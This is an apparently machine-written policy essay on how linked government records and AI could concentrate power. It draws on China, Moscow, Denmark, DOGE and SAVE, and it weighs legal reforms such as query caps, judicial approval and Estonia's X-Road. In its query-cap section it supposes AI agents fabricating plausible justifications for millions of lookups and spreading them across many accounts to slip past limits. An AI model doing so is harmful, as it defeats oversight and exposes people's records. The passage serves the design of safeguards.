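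Police agencies that bought more AI hired fewer officers afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the staff a government uses for political control, but it doesn't show that the remaining officers were less likely to refuse orders.

The study is limited evidence on this question. It concerns facial recognition rather than linked files, and police bought more high-resolution cameras at the same time, so the cameras alone may deter protesters. The counts of unrest come from news reports and include demands and threats as well as protests. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Because China was already an autocracy, the results are much more relevant to how a regime keeps power than to how a democracy might lose it.

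In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that where digital surveillance expanded in Chinese counties, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, while one that can identify them can punish them and spend less on everybody else. Surveillance made repression more selective but not cheaper overall, since spending on public security also rose.

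Moscow shows how few officers targeted repression can require. The metro's facial-recognition payment system, Sfera, was introduced to make paying fares more convenient. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, when no new protest was planned. A mass campaign like Xinjiang's needs tens of thousands of officers, but a city police force can easily manage 141 arrests. If the people arrested are the ones who organize everyone else, a shortage of officers offers little protection against repression.

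### Free countries with linked records

Denmark's experience suggests that linked records are not enough on their own to concentrate power. The country has given every resident a personal number since 1968, and in 1981 it ran a census entirely from its registers. Its officials can link health, tax, work and family records far more easily than American officials can. Yet Denmark remains among the world's freest countries, as do Norway, Sweden and Finland, which have similar registers.

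The Danish example is a strong objection to any claim that linkage by itself leads to tyranny, but it is weaker evidence that linkage is safe. Danes may have accepted the registers partly because they already trusted their government. The same system might have very different results in a country where officials abuse records.

Records can also outlast the government that collected them. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it took over detailed population registers that recorded people's religion. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians also point to other causes for the difference, including the kind of administration the Germans set up. But the Dutch resistance thought the registers important enough to set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943.

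A foreign invasion is an extreme case, and a democratic government can't reasonably design every tax file around one. Still, it shows why a country's freedom today is a poor guide to how a different government would use its records. Sania and colleagues left the study of features that might prevent harm to later work, so their comparison of six systems can't explain why Denmark has done so well.

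### Police, juries and courts

Even a very well-informed ruler depends on other people to use force. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had files on many of the organizers, but the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI has so far done much more to replace people in surveillance than in coercion.

A recent American case shows why courts matter and how little data a selective attack needs. In 2025 Bill Pulte, whom President Trump had appointed to regulate federal housing finance, referred several of the president's opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. One was Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump and won. Pulte said he was pursuing fraud wherever he found it. Prosecutors indicted James in October, but a judge dismissed the case the next month because the prosecutor's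 appointment was unlawful. Two grand juries then declined to indict her again.

The accusations against James required only a few mortgage documents, without AI or a national database. Judges and jurors prevented a trial, but she still had to defend herself against a federal indictment, and other officials could see that the same might happen to them.

Linked files would make such a search easier to repeat. Suppose any one file has a 5% chance of containing an apparent inconsistency about a particular person, such as two addresses both listed as the main home. An official who can search 20 files has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Most of these inconsistencies will be innocent, and a fair prosecutor would drop them. But an official looking for something to use against an opponent doesn't need a good case. Reading 20 files used to take enough work to discourage officials from searching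 without a reason.

### Who else can use the tools

Linked data and AI can also help the people who check a ruler. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" for judges and legislators as well as agencies. In one survey the essay cites, a fifth of US state legislative staff said they used AI. A legislator with a small staff could use a model to draft a bill without relying on a lobbyist, or to read thousands of letters from constituents.

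Investigators have gained a lot from linking records. In 2016, journalists searched the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents, to connect politicians with offshore companies. Inspectors general match records to find fraud.

But an auditor needs the records as well as the software, and the executive branch holds most of the records. A technology available to everyone can still favor the executive if no one else can use it on those records. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Better tools would not have helped them once they had lost access to the records.

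Courts also struggle to keep pace with agencies. AI may help a judge read a long record, but the judge still has to hear both sides, while an agency can copy a database in an afternoon. Schneier and Sanders sensibly want governments to use AI in ways that spread power out, but that would require the people who already hold the data to give up some of their advantage.

### Enforcing policy or seizing power

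Most of the American matches had ordinary purposes. Officials wanted to stop overpayments, collect child support or deport people they could legally deport. Trump had campaigned on deportation, and carrying out an election promise is not a seizure of power, even when an agency breaks a confidentiality law to do it. Unlawful enforcement can greatly harm the people affected without making the president harder to remove.

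Solove thinks more than enforcement is at stake. In August 2025 he called the administration "the most authoritarian government we've ever had in this country", though the internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in the 1940s is a reason to doubt that. He also said that nothing had yet put "a hard stop" to DOGE's data gathering. Courts have since barred the mass transfer of taxpayers' addresses.

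The argument best fits cases in which officials used records against political rivals or to affect who holds office. Hoover's files and Nixon's enemies list are examples, and the DOGE employee's agreement to share data with a group that hoped to overturn election results may be another. Among the large systems, SAVE comes closest because it affects who can vote. It has flagged so few voters, however, that its errors would not normally keep a national government in power, though they could decide a very close local race.

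The same system can serve both purposes. A tool that finds the current address of a person with a removal order could also find the address of a protest organizer, with little or no change to the software. Whether officials use it that way depends on legal authority, the people running it and whether anyone would find out. Amodei therefore wants new laws against AI-powered domestic surveillance, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

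### What data matching can test

The history of data matching is good evidence about access, because it shows how many people had to cooperate before an agency could use a file and what happened when some refused. On that point it somewhat supports the argument, since by 2025 a new agency head could open records on nearly the whole country over the previous head's objections.

This history is much weaker evidence about whether access to linked records leads to lasting control. No government in the American, German, Dutch or Australian cases since the 1960s used linked records to make itself impossible to remove, so there is no successful attempt to study. Historians also know mainly about abuses that somebody exposed. If small, loyal teams are better at keeping secrets, their projects will be missing from the evidence more often than projects that needed 3,000 clerks.

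Matches on names and numbers also can't show what happens when AI takes over work that needs judgment. The IRS search removed clerks from a task that a simple program could do, though badly. Finding out whether software could also replace investigators, prosecutors and supervisors would take a different kind of evidence. Researchers could start by recording, for each new use of government files, how many people had to approve it, whether anyone refused, and whether the work went ahead without those who refused, though agencies seldom publish any of this.

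## Measures that could contain linked data, judged against the record

In August 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, an episode the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer described in 2007. The law had kept census answers confidential, but in 1942 Congress let the commerce secretary release them to any agency that needed them for the war, even if other laws prohibited it. That power lapsed in 1947, and the ban on releasing census answers applied again.

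### Bans that Congress must override on purpose

A later Congress can change or repeal any ban, but careful drafting can keep a general law from overriding one by accident. Congress could name the laws that the ban prevails over, for example by stating that section 1373 of the immigration code gives no access to tax returns. It could also state that a later law creates an exception only by mentioning the ban, as it did in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. The second method is weaker because the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress can depart from such a rule by implication.

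The wording of the confidentiality rule mattered in the dispute over SAVE. Congress had made Social Security records confidential without mentioning immigration inquiries, and the Supreme Court's majority thought section 1373 probably prevailed over that rule. If Congress amended the rule to name section 1373, courts would have little left to interpret.

A ban of this kind applies no matter how cheaply AI can read the file, but it protects only one source. If the IRS refuses to provide an address, an agency may get it from Medicaid, buy it, or use a model to infer it from other records.

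*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a blueprint from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, proposes something closer to a closed list for the whole government. Congress would abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions and write the acceptable purposes into the Privacy Act. Its best example of the problem is a March 2025 order on improper payments, which directed agencies to add a routine use letting them send records to the Treasury. The White House budget office later supplied the exact wording. The purpose was good, but the executive branch had in effect written a new exception for the entire government.

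A closed list would slow useful sharing, such as the Treasury's use of Social Security's death file. The blueprint would keep routine uses with clear merit, such as responding to data breaches, but officials would still have to go back to Congress for any unforeseen use.

### Rules for the analysis itself

Language models open a gap in the Privacy Act, which covers only files that an agency searches by name or number. An official could ask a model to find every caseworker's note that mentions a particular mosque, without using anyone's name or number. An agency that only ever searched its notes this way could argue that the act didn't cover them. Germany's 2023 thresholds avoid this gap because they treat automated analysis as a separate intrusion.

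The *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, would close most of this gap. It would cover any personal information that an agency processes, including by analyzing it. Agencies could use records only for a legally authorized purpose and would have to disclose as little as that purpose required. The bill would also protect everyone in the United States, including visitors and people in the country illegally.

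But the Senate bill lets an agency cite an executive order as its authority, and an order to find waste anywhere could still authorize a great deal. Trahan's blueprint would end that option. The Senate bill also expands the 1988 act's definition of a matching program to include comparisons that use a single system of records, which would probably settle the argument over single queries. But it keeps the definition's focus on benefits, debts and federal personnel, so it still wouldn't cover a search for people to deport. It also keeps the exemption for most matches an agency makes with its own files.

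Regulating all analysis would burden a lot of harmless work. Trahan's office complains that the current act already makes low-risk uses "needlessly difficult" while riskier ones escape scrutiny. It wants requirements to depend on the possible harm. This is sensible, but an agency that rates its own projects will be tempted to call them low-risk.

### Who could refuse a match

The Data Integrity Boards had the power to refuse matches, but GAO found in 1993 that they had never used it. Trahan's office calls them "bureaucratic creatures that lack demonstrable value" and would replace them with chief privacy officers who report to agency heads. The record gives little reason to expect more from those officers, since officials overruled Homeland Security's on the five-year rule for counter-terrorism files.

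In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) calls for independent oversight. European data protection authorities are independent and can order a government agency to stop processing data, but they often act late. In 2022, the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 people, two years after the administration took the list offline.

An American regulator would also face a constitutional problem. A regulator in the executive branch could have the power to stop a match, but the president might dismiss its leaders, as Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2025. The president couldn't dismiss the leaders of a regulator in Congress, but it couldn't give agencies orders, because the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to carry out the laws it writes. The blueprint would put its watchdog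 in Congress, where it would receive automatic logs from agencies' riskiest systems and issue opinions that agencies could ignore.

Judges can refuse an agency's request without losing their jobs. Section 6103 already requires a judge's order before criminal investigators outside the IRS can see most of what taxpayers report about themselves. Congress could require similar approval for matches between agencies' records. Judges would usually hear only the government's side. They also couldn't review every check on a benefit claim, so the requirement would have to be limited to searches above a certain size or for purposes such as policing. An agency could use AI to split one large search into many small ones that fall below the threshold, so the law would need to count them together.

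### Suing before the data moves

The Privacy Act itself doesn't let courts order an agency to stop sharing records. The Senate bill would give them that power, as would the Federal Data Stewardship Act, a House bill announced on December 3, 2026 in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*.

With this change, plaintiffs in the DOGE cases would not have needed to show a "final" agency action or the lack of another adequate remedy. They would still have needed standing, which the Constitution requires, and the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a statutory violation does not by itself count as an injury for that purpose. To win an order at the start of a case, they would also still have had to show irreparable harm, the point on which they lost at the Fourth Circuit in April 2026.

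Congress could make that last step easier. In 2020 it told courts to presume irreparable harm in trademark cases once the owner shows a likely violation, unless the other side proves otherwise. The same presumption seems at least as justified for violations involving medical files.

People also need to know about a transfer before they can challenge it. A computer can copy millions of records in minutes, so a right to sue in advance does little without public notice and a waiting period, such as the 30 days in the 1988 act. The waiting period delays matches, and a judge who misjudged the harm could halt a useful one. Judge Hollander's order at Social Security reduced that risk by leaving some access in place.

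The Senate bill would also allow damages for distress, which would reverse the result in Stanmore Cooper's case. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully.

### Deleting data and what officials made from it

In the case over federal personnel records, the government told Judge Cote in July 2026 that it had found no evidence that anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data, and that she did not need to order anything further, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). As with the Cloudflare server at Social Security, the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody kept a record of the copies.

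Derived data are harder to trace. An address from a tax return might end up in a case note, then in an AI summary of the case, then in the training data for a model that ranks targets. Deleting the original leaves all of these in place. Trahan's office suggests that courts could order "algorithmic disgorgement", the destruction of a model built from improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to do this. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete its facial-recognition models.

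An agency could make such an order easier to obey by having its model look up records in a database instead of training on them. Removing a record from the database would then keep it out of later answers, though old summaries would remain.

Fixed deletion schedules have probably worked better than deletion orders. HHS must delete records in the National Directory of New Hires within 24 months, and nobody has to prove wrongdoing first. But deletion can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Australians who received Robodebt letters often needed old payslips to show that they owed nothing. A court may also need evidence of what an agency did, so a deletion order should require agencies to destroy the contents of each file but keep the log of who received it.

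### One query at a time

Estonia has connected its public databases since 2001 without merging them. Each agency keeps its own records, and a system called X-Road carries queries between agencies. The requesting agency's server signs and encrypts the query. The server of the agency holding the data checks that the requesting agency is allowed to make that kind of query, then sends the answer. Both servers keep a time-stamped log.

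Since 2017 Estonians have been able to use a data tracker on the state's website to see which agencies looked at their records, when and for what purpose. The tracker shows only queries to databases that have joined the service, and police can hide some queries.

The US Privacy Act has a paper version of this idea. Agencies must record most disclosures, and people can usually ask to see the list. But the duty doesn't cover disclosures to an agency's own employees under the need-to-know exception. DOGE's staff, whom agencies treated as employees, could therefore look at a person's file without it being listed.

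A log that lets people see who has viewed their records is a good deterrent to an official who wants to look up an ex-wife. It could also expose a mass search, because the same entry would appear in a million people's records. It does less to restrain a government that doesn't mind being seen. For example, the orders on DOGE's access were public.

Single queries also preserve some of the labor that once protected scattered records. If an official needs two minutes to look up one person and enter a reason, looking up 10 million people would take about 333,000 hours, or 167 officials working for a year. But 100 automated agents each making one query a second would finish in 28 hours, and a language model could write a plausible reason for every query. In 2021 a man in Tallinn exploited a security flaw and used automated queries to download about 286,000 identity photos from an Estonian state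 system.

A cap on queries should apply to the whole agency and to each purpose. A cap of 200 queries a day for each official would restore the limit, because the 10 million searches would again take about 200 officials a year. But if the cap applied to each account, the agency could open 10,000 accounts for its AI agents and finish the searches in five days. Some legitimate work, such as checking every payment against the death file, requires bulk queries, and Congress would have to exempt it by name.

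### Matching without names

Two agencies can find the people who appear in both their records without showing each other a full list of names. The US Agriculture Department does this to find people who receive food stamps in two states. According to Trahan's office, states turn names, Social Security numbers and birth dates into codes before sending them to a national clearinghouse, which compares only the codes. The system started in February 2024, and all states are due to join by October 2027.

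The simplest method is a *hash*, a formula that always turns the same input into the same code and is very hard to reverse. Changing one letter produces an unrelated code, so exact hashes fail to match a name with its misspelling. In 2009 Rainer Schnell, Tobias Bachteler and Jörg Reiher proposed splitting each name into pairs of letters and encoding the pairs. With a blank added at each end, SMITH has six pairs: `_S`, `SM`, `MI`, `IT`, `TH` and `H_`. The codes below are invented.

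| First file | Second file | Exact codes | Letter pairs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMITH | SMITH | 7f3a and 7f3a | 6 of 6 |
| SMITH | SMYTH | 7f3a and c91d | 4 of 6 |
| SMITH | JONES | 7f3a and 05be | 0 of 6 |

Both methods have known weaknesses. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who knows the formula can encode them all and look up the results. With an ordinary fast hash, this takes seconds. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this unless the attacker has the key. Encoded letter pairs keep some of the patterns in the names. The most common code in an American file probably stands for Smith, and researchers have used such patterns to recover names since at least 2011. If the file also contains free text, an AI model may identify people from that text without using the codes.

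Encoding would have been useful in SAVE, where Homeland Security received voters' full Social Security numbers and places of birth to check their citizenship. It would not have helped with the tax addresses, because ICE wanted the addresses themselves. Encoding also does not limit the purpose of a match. The Dutch SyRI system replaced names with codes, then restored the names of people its secret model flagged.

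Staff who see only codes also can't easily check a doubtful match, so they must send it back to the agencies that hold the records. And officials can ask for the names. In June 2025 Trahan and other members of Congress questioned the Agriculture Department about another project, which was consolidating personal data on food stamp applicants and recipients.

### Limits that AI companies set

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to restrict surveillance of Americans through their contracts with the Pentagon. A supplier can do this quickly, without waiting for Congress.

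Such terms would not have affected most of the matching that has caused disputes since 2025. SAVE and the IRS search needed no language model. If an agency does need one, it can turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A supplier can also drop its own terms when the contract comes up for renewal, and the people whose data are involved usually have no right to enforce them.

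The objection that private firms should not decide what a lawful government may do is strongest when soldiers or caseworkers already depend on a company's system. It is weaker when the company states its terms before signing, because the government can then buy from someone else. But a company may define mass surveillance more broadly than the law does and so prohibit useful work, such as searching millions of payments for organized fraud.

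Scott treats the dispute as a reason for Congress to act, which would be better than relying on either side. Congress could require every AI contract to include the same logging duties and limits on bulk analysis. Companies would then enforce a public rule that an agency couldn't avoid by changing suppliers.

### Bills in Congress and state laws

Democrats sponsored all four of these bills to amend or strengthen the Privacy Act:

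| Bill | Introduced | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act Modernization Act | March 2025 | Wider coverage, court orders and damages for distress |
| DOGE BROS Act | May 2025 | Higher penalties for breaking privacy laws |
| SAFE Act | August 2025 | A new right to sue under the Privacy Act |
| Federal Data Stewardship Act | December 2026 | Court orders, and reports to Congress restored |

The first has stayed in committee, according to BillTrack50's *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025* (2025). The Office of Sen. Warner (2025) announced the second, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the third in its *US Federal Government Privacy Obligations Bill Tracker*. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. The Federal Data Stewardship Act has about a month left, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce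 it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called Wyden's reforms helpful but "incremental".

Some states already have what these bills propose. Since 1977, California courts have been able to order state agencies to stop violating the state's records law, and to award damages for mental suffering. New York's Green Light Law of 2019 bars the state's motor vehicle department from giving records to immigration agencies without an order or warrant from a federal judge. A judge dismissed the Justice Department's challenge to that law in December 2025, though the Supreme Court's later reading of section 1373 may lead to another challenge. In 2025, Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

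State laws protect the records that states hold, but they can do little to protect a copy held by the federal government, as the twenty states that sued over Medicaid data found.

### Accuracy or separation

Some people who favor linking records think keeping them separate is the wrong goal. In their view, wrong decisions cause most of the harm to citizens, and the remedy is current data, a person who checks the result, and a fair hearing. Separation can also cause errors, as it did in Social Security's outdated citizenship records.

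The table gives a rough judgment of whether each measure would have prevented four past episodes.

| Measure | Tax addresses sent to ICE | DOGE at Social Security | SAVE's bulk voter checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific ban | Yes, if it excluded requests for addresses alone | Only if it bound the agency's own staff | Probably, if it named section 1373 | No |
| Judge's approval in advance | Probably | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |
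| Right to an early court order | Only with public notice | Doubtful | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Cap on queries | Yes | No, if administrators could bypass it | Yes | It would have slowed the scheme |
| Encoded matching | No | No | In part | No |
| Verification and a hearing | No | No | Only the wrongful removals | Yes |
| AI company's terms | No | No | No | No |

Verification works best where the harm comes from a mistaken decision. It would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts. Keeping the records separate would have been a poor substitute, because a welfare agency needs to know what claimants earn. The case for putting accuracy first is therefore strong for benefits.

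It is much weaker for policing and politics. ICE wanted accurate addresses, and Hoover's files were useful to him because they were true. In *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, Ozer (2025) argues that the procedural safeguards Americans have relied on for five decades have failed to restrain either government or business. She prefers the older idea of limiting what anyone may collect. The law professor Arthur Miller urged this in the late 1960s, saying of some sensitive data that "we just shouldn't collect it—period!"

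The government must collect some data to pay a benefit, so limits on collection can't replace a hearing for someone whose benefit is at stake. But people can seek a hearing only on a decision they know about. Officials don't notify someone they are watching, or whose file they are reading for something to use later, so that person has no chance to respond.
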